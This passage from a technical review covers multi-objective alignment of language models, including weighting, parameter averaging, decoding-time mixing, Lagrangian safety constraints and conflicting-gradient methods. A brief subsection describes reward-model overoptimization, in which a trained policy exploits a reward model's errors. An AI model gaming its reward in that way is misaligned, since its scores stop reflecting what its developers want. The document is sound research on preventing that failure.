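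*ParetoHqD* (Gu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation needed for each run by fine-tuning a model to imitate a small set of existing responses selected for each weighting. Gu, Wang and colleagues object to selecting them by weighted score, because very different responses can have the same score. With equal weights, A and B both score 0.5, so a model might learn to imitate both instructions and refusals at once.

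They draw a line from the ideal point through a compromise point that depends on the weights, and take the responses nearest the line. The candidates come from the dataset's Pareto frontier and, if there are too few, from the frontier of the remaining responses. In the car example with equal weights, the line runs from (1, 1) through (0.5, 0.5), and C lies exactly on it.

Their objection holds for picking individual responses from a list, but it is weaker against a weighted sum of a policy's average scores, because a mix of A and B averages higher than C on both objectives.

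### Combining models at decoding

The closed-form solution also suggests a way to serve every weighting with only one model per objective. If each model is the exact solution for its own reward, with the same β and the same reference model, then multiplying their probabilities gives the solution for the weighted sum:

π\*(y|x) ∝ π₁(y|x)^w₁ · π₂(y|x)^w₂ · … · πₙ(y|x)^wₙ.

The reference probabilities combine into a single π₀ because the weights add up to one, while the rewards add up in the exponent. In the car example, the model trained only for helpfulness gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.902, 0.017 and 0.082. Training only for harmlessness swaps the values for A and B. For each response, the square root of the product of the two models' probabilities is 0.122, 0.122 and 0.082. Rescaled to add up to one, these become 0.374, 0.374 and 0.251, the same probabilities as training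 with equal weights.

Choosing one of the two models by coin toss would produce C only 8% of the time. Multiplying their probabilities favours C because neither model gives it a very low probability, whereas each gives almost no probability to either A or B. The coin toss has higher average scores, (0.492, 0.492), but its divergence is 0.179, and it does worse once the penalty is included.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, apply this rule during text generation. At each step, every model gives its probabilities for the next token. The method multiplies the logarithms of these probabilities by the weights, adds them up, and picks the token with the highest total. It needs no reward models or further training, and a user can change the weights at any time.

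The formula is exact for whole responses but not when applied one token at a time. Two models may agree that a response should begin with "You" and then disagree about everything that follows. Multiplying the probabilities of complete responses would make that opening less likely, but the token-by-token rule cannot account for the later disagreement. Always picking the most probable token also loses the benefits of sampling. In the car example, the solution for a weight of 0.7 gives A two-thirds of the time, but a program that picks the most probable response always gives A. With equal weights, it gives either A or B, whichever the tie-break selects, and never C.

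The separate models must share a token vocabulary, and all of them have to run for every token, which takes more memory and computation than running a single model. Shi and colleagues reduce the memory needed by storing each variant as a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a shared network. They also prove that the loss from combining the models is small if the errors in their log probabilities for responses are small and the models stay close to the reference model. However, the errors must be small for every response, and they can add up over the tokens of a long response.

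For an assistant with equal weights on helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the method scored 12.8% higher overall than averaging the models' parameters. Retraining did better at balancing harmlessness with humour. The method always picks the top token, so it does not define a sampling policy whose KL divergence the researchers could measure. Instead, they present example texts as evidence that the responses stay close to the reference model's.

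They also combined three existing models that specialised in code, safety and general quality. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combined model scored 45.1 on a coding test, where the best of the three scored 41.7, and 53.0 on a reasoning test, where the best scored 49.4. This seems to go beyond a compromise between the models. But the combined model runs 33 billion parameters at once, while the largest of the three has 13 billion, so there's no reason to expect it to have the same frontier as any one of them.

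### Averaging parameters

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, also train one model per reward, all starting from the same network, but then average the models' parameters. If these are θ₁, …, θₙ, the merged model has parameters λ₁θ₁ + … + λₙθₙ, where the coefficients add up to one. The developer can use the reward weights as coefficients or try several sets on a validation sample. The merged model is no larger or slower than any of the originals, but Gupta and colleagues point out that merging takes a lot of computation if every request comes with its own weights.

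It is surprising that merging models by averaging their parameters works at all, since a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on a version of linear mode connectivity, which requires the merged model to score at least as high on each reward as the weighted average of the original models' scores. They argue that this tends to hold because fine-tuning from the same starting point keeps the models close, and they prove an approximate version for a simplified case with quadratic rewards.

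According to Shi and colleagues, averaging models' parameters works as well as combining their probabilities if the models differ only in a final linear layer. In that case, averaging the parameters also averages the scores that determine the next token, which is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities.

They also describe a case in which averaging parameters fails. An attention layer, which determines how much each token draws on the others, multiplies "queries" by "keys" to compare them. Reversing the signs of the parameters that produce both doesn't change the layer's output, but averaging the reversed parameters with the originals gives zero, so two models that behave identically can have an average that doesn't work. Shi and colleagues prove more generally that the best policy for a weighted sum may not be any of the averages. Models that start from the same network and change little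 are unlikely to end up with reversed signs, so averaging may work well in practice, though without any guarantee.

Rame and colleagues tested the averaging method on summaries, using a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters and two reward models. The merged models scored above the straight line between the two originals. The researchers also compared them with models retrained for each weighting, measuring the area between each curve and an ideal point, where smaller is better. On news articles, the area was 0.367 for the merged models and 0.340 for the retrained ones. On Reddit posts, it was 1.176 and 1.186. With only two training runs, averaging came close to retraining on news articles and did slightly better on Reddit posts.

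### One model that takes the weights as input

A developer can also train a single model to follow weights given in its prompt. Gupta and colleagues call their version multi-objective online DPO (MO-ODPO). At each training step, MO-ODPO draws random weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, and puts them before a prompt. The model produces two responses, and the reward models score them without the weights as input. The response with the higher weighted score becomes the preferred one in an ordinary DPO update.

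The method needs one training run and adds almost no computation when the model is used. It assumes that one network can learn all the policies and select the right one from a few numbers. It also uses only the order of the two scores, so a pair whose scores differ by 0.01 counts as much as a pair whose scores differ by a full point. The trained model therefore may not match the closed-form solution, even for weights that appeared often in training.

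Gupta and colleagues compared the MO-ODPO model with others at the same total training time, using Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra as the judge. A model won if it was better on one quality and at least tied on the other. MO-ODPO's win rates were 3 to 15% higher than those of its competitors. In the abstract, Gupta and colleagues claim that MO-ODPO dominates existing methods, but in the results section they make an exception for averaging the parameters of models trained with online DPO. The averaged models reached the highest values on the individual rewards, while MO-ODPO offered better compromises between them.

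The results depend on how the program draws the weights. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, when the program drew extreme weights too often, the model could be either helpful or harmless but could not balance the two. On summaries, when it drew balanced weights too often, the model made much the same compromise whatever the weights. The best setting differed between the two tasks, so a developer may have to search for it, which adds to the computation needed for the single run.

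*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ties the scores to the weights more directly. Its method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), also writes the weights into the prompt. MOC maximises the weighted sum but penalises the squared difference between the average rewards and the weights once that difference exceeds a threshold. A coefficient that changes during training balances the two aims. With weights of (0.7, 0.3), the penalty pushes the model's average rewards towards (0.7, 0.3). In the car example, this point is on the unpenalised frontier, though maximising an ordinary weighted sum would not lead to it.

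This gives finer control, but it only makes sense if the rewards have comparable scales. It can also favour a dominated policy. A policy that scores (0.9, 0.5) dominates one that scores (0.7, 0.3), but with those weights the second incurs a smaller penalty. He et al. accept this to some extent, arguing that a model should match what a user asked for rather than always aim for the highest scores.

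The MOC paper reports training a 7-billion-parameter model on a single A6000 graphics card, with an amount of computation it describes as comparable to RLHF with one reward. On helpfulness and humour, increasing the weight on one reward always shifted the balance of scores towards it. Models retrained separately for each weighting were just as consistent, so MOC's advantage here was that it needed less computation.

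### Comparing frontiers by hypervolume

Since each method produces a set of reward vectors and not a single score, researchers need some way to compare whole sets. The usual measure is hypervolume. One chooses a reference point worse than all the results, and measures the volume of the region between it and the reward vectors, counting every point that at least one of them matches or beats on all objectives. Mukherjee, Lalitha and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Objective Alignment of Large Language Models Through Hypervolume Maximization*, describe it as the area covered by a set of overlapping rectangles. For two policies with scores (a₁, b₁) and (a₂, b₂) and a reference point of (0, 0), it is

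a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − min(a₁, a₂) · min(b₁, b₂).

The last term removes the overlap, which would otherwise count twice. For the policies at (0.745, 0.214) and (0.475, 0.475), the hypervolume is 0.283. Adding the policy with a weight of 0.3 on helpfulness, at (0.214, 0.745), raises it to 0.341. If every policy in one set is dominated by some policy in another, the second set has the larger hypervolume, but a larger hypervolume does not show that one set dominates the other.

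Mukherjee and colleagues also use hypervolume as a training target. Their method trains several output layers on a shared network to jointly cover as much volume as possible, without anyone choosing weights. Instead of average rewards, it measures how probable each policy makes the responses in a dataset, with higher-scoring responses counting for more. The policies that cover the most volume by this measure may not cover the most volume in average rewards. The exact formula has a term for every non-empty subset of policies, so five policies require 31 terms and ten require over a thousand.

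He and colleagues report a hypervolume of 14.176 for MOC on helpfulness and humour, against 6.769 for models retrained with a weighted sum. But they ran MOC at eleven weightings and retraining at only five, and adding points can raise hypervolume, as the third policy did above, but never lower it. The number of points cannot explain the whole gap, since parameter averaging also had eleven weightings and reached only 6.100. On helpfulness and harmlessness the gap was much smaller, with 10.220 for MOC and 9.047 for retraining. All these scores come from reward models, and He and colleagues acknowledge that human judgements would be stronger evidence.

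The choice of reference point can reverse a ranking. Measured from (0, 0), a policy at (0.8, 0.2) covers 0.16 and one at (0.45, 0.4) covers 0.18. Measured from (−1, −1), they cover 2.16 and 2.03. It therefore helps to look at the curves as well as the totals, because if one curve lies outside another everywhere, their ranking does not depend on the reference point.

Even then, the better curve need not be the true frontier, and Rame and colleagues acknowledge that a better starting model, algorithm or dataset could improve on the one they plot. Measurement error aside, each plotted point shows that a policy with those scores exists. By the mixing argument, choosing between two models at random can also reach any point on the straight line between them. The plot does not rule out policies beyond these points and lines.

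Some points may also look better than they are. Zhou and colleagues tested their models repeatedly during training. To make their plots clearer, they left out results that were not on any front. When scores are noisy, picking the best of many results tends to favour lucky measurements. For questions about a given text, they also scored answers with the same reward models they had used in training. They recognised that this could bias the results and used a stronger KL penalty to limit the bias.

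He and colleagues write that a rival method without explicit policy improvement has limited ability to push the frontier outwards. But if any policy the network can represent counts as attainable, better training only brings the models closer to a fixed frontier. A gap between two methods' curves then shows that the worse method could have improved by at least that much, but not how far the better one still is from the frontier.

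## Constraints: maximising one reward while holding another above a floor

A developer may not know how much helpfulness a point of harmlessness is worth, but may still know how harmless the model has to be. The problem is then to find the policy π that maximises

J_help(π) subject to J_harm(π) ≥ b,

where J_help and J_harm are the policy's average scores and b is the floor. In RLHF, the usual KL penalty is subtracted from the helpfulness.

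In the locked-car example, response A (full instructions) scores (1, 0) and response B (a refusal) scores (0, 1). Without the KL penalty, the best policy for a floor of 0.3 gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, and scores (0.7, 0.3). This policy is as helpful as the floor allows, because giving A more often would push the second score below 0.3.

### The multiplier as a price

The standard method combines the objective and the constraint in one formula, the Lagrangian:

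L(π, λ) = J_help(π) + λ · (J_harm(π) − b).

λ is the Lagrange multiplier, which cannot be negative. The goal is to find the policy that maximises L when λ is chosen to minimise it. If the policy falls below the floor, the bracket is negative, so raising λ lowers L without limit. If the policy is above the floor, L is lowest when λ is zero.

At the solution, λ is the price of the constraint, meaning the helpfulness lost for each point by which the floor rises. In the car example, raising the floor from 0.3 to 0.4 lowers the best helpfulness from 0.7 to 0.6, so λ is 1. The price can vary along the frontier. Suppose again that a second prompt, as common as the first, has two possible responses that score (1, 0.8) and (0.6, 1). The price then depends on the floor:

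| Floor | Best average scores | Multiplier | Equivalent weight on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | (1, 0.4) | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.9 | (0.5, 0.9) | 1 to 2 | 1/3 to 1/2 |
| 0.95 | (0.4, 0.95) | 2 | 1/3 |

The lowest floor costs nothing because the most helpful policy already meets it.

Developers do not know the price in advance, so the training loop has to find it. The loop first improves the policy for the combined reward r_help + λ · r_harm. It then estimates the average harmlessness of recent responses and changes the multiplier to

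max(0, λ + η · (b − J_harm)),

where η is a step size. The multiplier rises when the policy breaks the floor and falls when there is slack.

### What a constraint adds to a weight

For any given λ, maximising the Lagrangian is the same as maximising a weighted sum, with weights of 1/(1 + λ) on helpfulness and λ/(1 + λ) on harmlessness. With one prompt and a floor of 0.3, λ is 1 and the weights are equal. Equal weights alone do not single out the 70% mix, because every mix of A and B has the same weighted sum. The floor selects one of these mixes, at (0.7, 0.3). That point was already on the frontier, so the floor gives the developer more control but no new point.

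With the KL penalty, even this advantage disappears in theory, because each λ then has a single best policy. If β is 0.25 and the reference model assigns equal probability to A, B and the vaguer response C, a floor of 0.3 leads to a multiplier of about 0.76. The policy gives A 59% of the time, B 23% and C 18%, and scores (0.66, 0.3). A developer who fixed λ at 0.76 from the start would be training towards the same policy, so the constraint's contribution is to find that value.

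This equivalence between floors and weights needs two conditions. One is that the attainable set is convex, which holds if all stochastic policies are available. If the model must instead always give the same response, then C, which scores (0.4, 0.4), is the best choice for a floor of 0.3. A constraint can therefore pick out a point in a dent in the frontier, but Lagrangian training still cannot find that point because it maximises a weighted sum at every step.

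The other condition, known as Slater's condition, is that some policy strictly exceeds the floor. A floor of 1 in the car example fails this condition, because always refusing meets the floor but no policy exceeds it. With the KL penalty, no finite multiplier λ is then large enough, since the best policy for any finite λ still gives A occasionally.

### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, brought Lagrangian training to language models. They first had to make the floor meaningful, because scores from a Bradley-Terry model have no natural zero and a floor on them would be arbitrary.

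The researchers therefore asked crowdworkers for safety labels as well as comparisons. A response counted as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and self-harm. The crowdworkers then ranked the responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model learned to give unsafe responses a cost above zero and safe ones a cost below zero. The constraint was a ceiling on the average cost, set at 0 in the first round of training and at −3 in the next two.

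Crowdworkers also agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately (69% and 67% of the time, respectively) than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that follows instructions but often gives harmful answers. In each round they collected new responses and annotations, trained new reward and cost models, and continued training the policy from the previous round. From the second round on, they added prompts that had provoked harmful answers from the latest model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human evaluations, the final model gained 364 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%.

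Since both qualities improved so much, Alpaca-7B must have been far inside the frontier of what its network could do. These results don't isolate the effect of the constraint, because each round also added new data. For a closer test, Dai and colleagues trained models with the weight on the cost fixed at one of seven values from 0.01 to 100, and had GPT-4 judge them. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better but still fell short of Safe RLHF.

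In theory some fixed weight has the same optimum as the constraint, so this gap does not show that constraints reach better points. The researchers may not have tried the best weight. A changing multiplier may also have helped training by giving harmlessness more weight early on and less once the model was safe enough.

Later work has changed the training method more than the problem. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) updates the policy with a version of DPO, which cuts the number of models to train from three to two.

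### Limits on rewards that stop being reliable

Constraints can also stop a policy from exploiting a reward model's errors. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of the reply in the dataset, and the other measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. As a substitute for human judgement, they averaged several other automatic measures of quality and diversity. When they trained on either reward alone, this average rose at first and then fell. They call the reward level at the peak the proxy point.

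They then made closeness to the original model the objective and turned the proxy points into constraints. One version treated each proxy point as a floor, and another treated it as an exact target, with a multiplier that could become negative to push a reward back down. Both versions scored higher in evaluation than ordinary training with fixed weights, even with the best weights from ten trial runs. The exact targets did slightly better than the floors by the end.

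Exact targets can rule out policies that score higher on both rewards. This is reasonable if the extra reward comes from errors in the reward models, because the higher-scoring policy may then actually be worse.

But the targets have to be accurate. When Moskovitz and colleagues set them 10% too low, the evaluation score rose faster at first but levelled off lower. Setting them 10% too high also made the results worse, because training put too little weight on closeness to the original model and pushed the rewards past the point where they were useful. The researchers had to check the evaluation score repeatedly to find good targets. That would be expensive with human judges, and reward models are used mainly to avoid that expense.

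### Floors on preferences

*Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization*, a doctoral thesis (Agnihotri, 2025), puts floors on preferences instead of reward scores. Its method, MOPO, maximises the probability that annotators prefer the policy's responses to those of a comparison model on one primary quality, minus a KL penalty. On every other quality, the same probability must reach a floor. A floor of 0.6 means the policy has to win at least 60% of comparisons on that quality. Such a floor is easier to interpret than a reward score, although it depends on how good the comparison model is.

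The exact solution again tilts the reference model, this time by the preference probabilities, with the multipliers as weights on the secondary qualities. These probabilities are estimated from a finite dataset, and errors in them matter more in a constraint than in the objective, because the objective only requires ranking responses correctly while a floor depends on the actual values. MOPO therefore applies each floor to a pessimistic estimate. It reweights the data so that the policy scores as low as possible on that quality, within a limit on how far the reweighted data may diverge from the original.

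At regular intervals, MOPO also replaces the reference model with a recent version of the policy and resets the floors in proportion to what the policy has achieved. Agnihotri reports that updating the reference model makes training more stable. But floors that follow the policy are no longer minimums that someone chose in advance.

The thesis motivates MOPO with a toy problem whose frontier is known. A constrained solution came close to the frontier, while DPO trained on preferences from a weighted sum missed large parts of it. Agnihotri attributes this to DPO's bias towards a single weighting. That is a reason to try several weightings, but it doesn't show that no weighting can reach those parts.

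### Unattainable floors and unstable multipliers

A developer who sets a floor may not know whether any policy can meet it. Two floors can also be attainable separately but not together. In the car example, a policy can reach 0.6 for helpfulness or 0.6 for harmlessness, but not both, since the two averages add up to at most 1. If no policy can meet a floor, the training loop keeps raising that floor's multiplier, λ. With a harmlessness floor of 1.2, λ would keep growing even after the car policy had come to refuse every time.

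A fixed penalty avoids this runaway growth. It subtracts κ times the shortfall when the policy is below the floor, and nothing otherwise. In the car example, with a floor of 0.3 and no KL penalty, any κ above 1 produces exactly the 70% mix, while any κ below 1 produces a policy that always gives A. The developer only needs to choose a κ safely above this threshold. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the learned multiplier with a fixed penalty.

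Even when a floor is attainable, training can fail to settle on a policy that meets it. Suppose the floor is 0.3, the step size is 1, and training always finds the best response for the current multiplier. While λ is below 1, the policy gives A and λ rises by 0.3 per update. Once λ passes 1, the policy switches to B and λ falls by 0.7. The policy keeps switching between the two. Over many updates it gives A 70% of the time and B 30%, which is the correct mix, but developers usually deploy only the final model, which gives just one of them.

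Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, explain why the problem is general. In the simplest case, one variable is adjusted to raise the product x · y and the other to lower it. The solution is (0, 0), but if both variables take small steps at the same time, they circle it and drift outwards. With a step size of 0.1, the distance from the solution grows by about 0.5% per step. The KL penalty makes the policy's side better behaved, but the Lagrangian is still linear in the multiplier, so standard methods generally guarantee only that the average over training converges.

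One alternative is to train the policy almost to its optimum before each change in the multiplier, which takes a lot of compute. Another is to calculate the best multiplier from the closed-form solution and then train once. This takes less compute, but a real network may not be able to represent the closed-form policy, in which case the constrained reward may fall below the floor.

Li and colleagues propose optimistic updates, which predict where the policy and the multiplier will move next and use those predictions to correct each step. They prove that the final policy converges to the optimum if training can choose any probabilities for the responses. For a neural-network policy, they prove only that it ends up near the optimum, at a distance that depends on estimation errors and the network's limitations. Their proof assumes Slater's condition, so it doesn't apply when no policy can meet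 the floors.

Moskovitz and colleagues dealt with instability more simply, by keeping the effective multipliers within fixed bounds. They also reduced the momentum in the multiplier updates, because momentum kept a multiplier high too long after the policy met its constraint.

### Average harmlessness and individual prompts

A policy can meet its floor and still give dangerous answers. The car policy with a floor of 0.3 gives full instructions 70% of the time. Harmless answers to other questions can also offset dangerous ones in the average. If nine prompts in ten are innocent and every response to them scores 1 for harmlessness, the policy can meet a floor of 0.9 while always answering the tenth with A. Adding innocent prompts to the training data would weaken the constraint further without making the model safer.

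Dai and colleagues first required every response to every prompt to be safe, then replaced this with a constraint on the average because reinforcement learning could not easily guarantee the original version. Their ceiling of −3 adds a margin of safety, but it still applies only to the average. In the car example, a floor of 0.3 on every response would exclude A, and the best policy would always give C. Average helpfulness would fall from 0.7 to 0.4.

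Some successors to Safe RLHF strengthen the constraint without going that far. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two. HC-RLHF requires high confidence that the policy is safe, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the model's parameters unchanged and balances reward against cost during text generation.

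Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, offer a guaranteed bound on average risk without retraining. Their system uses two models to choose from a list of possible answers. For example, the primary model may score the answers for helpfulness, while a more cautious guardian model scores them for safety. If the primary model's top-scoring answer leads all the others by more than a set margin, the system uses it. Otherwise, the guardian chooses among the answers within that margin of the top score. A wider margin leaves more decisions to the guardian.

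The developer sets the margin with a sample of n calibration prompts. The loss on each prompt is the difference between the guardian's score for its favourite answer and its score for the best answer within the margin. If losses run from 0 to 1, the system uses the smallest margin for which

(total loss + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ the risk budget.

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst possible loss on the next prompt. With 400 prompts, a budget of 10% and losses of either 0 or 1, the system can make at most 39 errors in the sample. The expected loss on a new prompt is then within the budget, however the two models work internally.

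In a test on factual questions, the primary model was a small version of GPT-4.1 with 55.9% accuracy, and the guardian was the full version with 83.3%. A budget of 10 percentage points gave 76.6% accuracy at about two-thirds of the guardian's cost. Choosing between the models at random was 3.1 points less accurate at the same cost, but it did slightly better with the loosest budget.

Overman and Bayati also tested the method on 3,552 pairs of responses in which the more helpful response was the less safe one. The average loss stayed within every budget they tried, and the system did better than choosing at random between the primary model and the guardian. But their guardian looked up the annotators' harmfulness labels for each response, which a deployed system would not have.

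Like an average floor, the guarantee allows large losses on some prompts if losses on others are small. It also measures risk relative to the guardian, so it offers no protection against the guardian's own mistakes. It assumes that new prompts resemble the calibration sample, but people seeking dangerous answers have good reason to write prompts that do not.

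## Why training can stop short of the frontier

Weights and floors select a point on the frontier to aim for, but training may not reach it. Average rewards are linear in the probabilities of the responses, which gives the attainable set its simple shape. But training changes these probabilities only indirectly, by adjusting the network's parameters in small steps along a gradient, the direction in which an objective rises fastest. As functions of the parameters, the objectives can have several peaks and large, almost flat areas, so training can end well below the highest point.

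The locked-car example contains such a flat area. Response A (full instructions) scores (1, 0) for helpfulness and harmlessness, B (a refusal) scores (0, 1), and C (a vague description) scores (0.4, 0.4). Suppose a model gives C 99.8% of the time and A and B 0.1% each. An even mix of A and B would score about 0.1 higher on both objectives. But the helpfulness gradient's component for A is only A's probability multiplied by the difference between A's score and the average, or about 0.001 × 0.6 = 0.0006. If the model always gave C, both gradients would be exactly zero.

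Training also has to estimate gradients from a limited number of samples. If sixteen responses are drawn from this model, all sixteen are C about 97% of the time. GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of responses within a group, so sixteen identical rewards provide no learning signal.

### Pareto stationarity

Hairi and colleagues note that when the objectives are not convex, finding even a weakly Pareto-optimal policy is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. Researchers therefore usually settle for a Pareto stationary policy. The parameters θ are Pareto stationary if there are weights α₁, …, αₙ, none of them negative and adding up to one, for which

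α₁∇J₁(θ) + … + αₙ∇Jₙ(θ) = 0.

With two objectives, this means the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or at least one of them is zero. Either way, no direction raises both objectives at once. Every policy on the frontier has this property, since otherwise a small step would lead to a policy that dominates it.

A stationary policy need not be on the frontier, because gradients only describe how the objectives change near the current parameters. The model that always gives C is stationary, but the even mix of A and B dominates it. This can also happen when the gradients are nonzero. The gradients for helpfulness and harmlessness may point in opposite directions at the current parameters, while very different parameters would score higher on both. If every objective were concave in the parameters, a stationary policy would be at least weakly Pareto optimal, but this isn't guaranteed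 for neural networks.

Even getting close to a stationary policy takes many samples. In Hairi and colleagues' algorithm, the number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/ε², where ε is the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples.

### Gradients that conflict

Training can also make one objective worse long before the model reaches a stationary point. Suppose a network has two parameters, and the gradients of its two objectives are (1, 0) and (−1.8, 2.4). Their plain average is (−0.4, 1.2). A small step changes each objective at a rate equal to the dot product of the step's direction and that objective's gradient. A step along the average therefore raises the second objective at a rate of 3.6 but lowers the first at a rate of 0.4.

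Jean-Antoine Désidéri's multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) looks for the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible. For two gradients g₁ and g₂ that conflict, the weight on the first is

α₁ = (‖g₂‖² − g₁·g₂) / ‖g₁ − g₂‖² = 10.8 / 13.6 ≈ 0.79.

The second gradient gets a weight of about 0.21, and the combination is about (0.42, 0.49). This direction raises both objectives at the same rate, 0.42. If the shortest combination has length zero, the model is Pareto stationary. Otherwise, a small enough step along it improves every objective.

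In *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to the equal rates because an objective near its maximum will hold back one that still has far to rise. Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length raised to a power p before finding the shortest combination. The second gradient in the example is three times as long as the first, so the second objective improves three times as fast with p = 1 and nine times as fast with p = 2. They claim in the abstract that GAPO converges towards a Pareto optimal solution, but they prove only that each step improves every objective until the model is stationary. Even this holds only for exact gradients of all the parameters, whereas Li and colleagues calculate the weights from the last layer alone to save memory.

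Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on prompts from a safety dataset and scored it with the reward models used in training. On test prompts from the same dataset, GAPO with p = 1 scored 7.48 for helpfulness and 7.92 for harmlessness. MGDA scored 7.34 and 5.94, and Safe RLHF, which uses a Lagrange multiplier, scored 5.02 and 1.83. Li and colleagues suspect that the starting model already came close to meeting Safe RLHF's safety limit, so the multiplier soon fell. That could explain the low harmlessness score but not the low helpfulness score, because a smaller multiplier should leave training freer to improve helpfulness.

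On a second set of prompts, from a different dataset, GAPO scored 12.56 for helpfulness, while a model trained only for helpfulness scored 9.44. No model could outscore a perfectly optimised single-objective model on that objective. The helpfulness-only model did score higher than GAPO on the first dataset, so it may have generalised less well to new prompts. An ideal point estimated from such models can therefore be too low.

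GAPO does not account for a user's priorities, so Li and colleagues add a variant, P-GAPO, that scales the gradients to length one and averages them using the user's weights. With two objectives and equal weights, this gives the same direction as GAPO with p = 1. With weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the direction in the example is (−0.28, 0.64), which lowers the first objective, so the guarantee no longer holds. Two opposing gradients of length one also never cancel when the weights are unequal, so in theory the model would keep drifting towards the favoured objective, and its final balance would depend on when training stopped. In the experiments, P-GAPO mostly did better than a fixed weighted sum with weights of 0.4 and 0.6, but did slightly worse with weights of 0.2 and 0.8.

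### Avoiding the cost of separate gradients

MGDA needs a separate gradient for each objective over all the parameters, which takes a lot of memory and computation in a large model. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) replaces the gradients with advantages, which measure how much better a response did than expected. Its method, PAMA, sets every negative advantage to zero, then chooses the weights that make the weighted sum of the advantages as small as possible. Since none is negative, this sum equals the smallest advantage. A response with advantages of 0.5 and 0.2 counts as 0.2, and one with 0.5 and −0.2 counts as zero.

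He and Maghsudi prove that PAMA converges to a Pareto stationary point, but their proof applies to the altered objectives, which leave out the negative advantages. Suppose the car model gives A, B and C equally often, for average scores of (0.467, 0.467). A beats the average only on helpfulness, B only on harmlessness, and C on neither. If PAMA applies its rule to each response separately, as the description of the algorithm suggests, all three count as zero and training stops. Yet giving C less often, and A and B more often, would raise both averages, so the model would have stopped at a point that is not even Pareto stationary for the real rewards.

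In a small test where GPT-2 wrote film reviews meant to be positive and long, PAMA scored higher than a fixed weighted sum on both sentiment (2.32 against 1.62) and length (1.42 against 1.23). With the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, PAMA scored higher on harmlessness (0.44 against −0.13) but lower on length (3.14 against 5.35), so neither model dominated the other.

*Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* reports that models trained with its version of PAMA solved 36% of a set of mathematics problems, while those trained with fixed weighted sums solved about 83%. He and Maghsudi's code was not public, so errors in the reimplementation may explain the low score, but a rule that ignores most responses could also produce it.

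### Correcting a weighted gradient

MGDA and GAPO improve every objective but let the gradients decide the balance. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, start from the user's weights instead. Their method, RACO, trains directly on comparisons, with a separate DPO loss for each objective. It first computes the ordinary weighted gradient g₀ and then adds a correction that helps the objectives g₀ would neglect. The corrected direction is

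g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · G / ‖G‖,

where G is another weighted sum of the gradients and c, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the correction. RACO first chooses the weights in G to help the objective that would otherwise gain least. It then clips them so that none exceeds the user's own weight for that objective. If the correction weights are 0.6 and 0.4 and the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2, clipping leaves 0.6 and 0.2.

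| Rule | Direction | Rate for objective 1 | Rate for objective 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | (−0.40, 1.20) | −0.40 | 3.60 |
| MGDA | (0.42, 0.49) | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| GAPO, p = 1 | (0.20, 0.40) | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| GAPO, p = 2 | (0.05, 0.21) | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| RACO, equal weights, c = 0.4 | (0.11, 1.20) | 0.11 | 2.69 |

Here RACO keeps most of the plain average's progress on the second objective and turns the loss on the first into a small gain. But with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 and the same c, the direction is (−0.33, 1.92), and the first objective falls.

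Chen and colleagues prove that any point RACO converges to is stationary for the user's weighted loss, and therefore also Pareto stationary. Ordinary training on the weighted loss also aims for such a point, so RACO's advantage has to come from the path it takes and which stationary point it reaches. They also prove that, with two objectives, clipping the correction never reduces the progress a step is guaranteed to make on the weighted loss, compared with leaving the same correction unclipped.

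In one experiment, models were trained to write summaries that were both good and short. With a weight of 0.8 on quality, RACO and two competing methods all improved the quality score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but only RACO also improved conciseness. On safety data, GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of the two competitors, giving priority to harmlessness. With a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness, RACO won 53% to 77% of the comparisons, depending on the model and competitor. With a weight of 0.2, it sometimes won fewer than half, because the competitors gave up more helpfulness for harmlessness.

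### Changing the weights during training

*Dynamic Reward Weighting* proposes two ways of adjusting the rewards as training proceeds. The first keeps the user's weights and multiplies the whole weighted reward by

0.5 + 1.5 · tanh(ΔHV),

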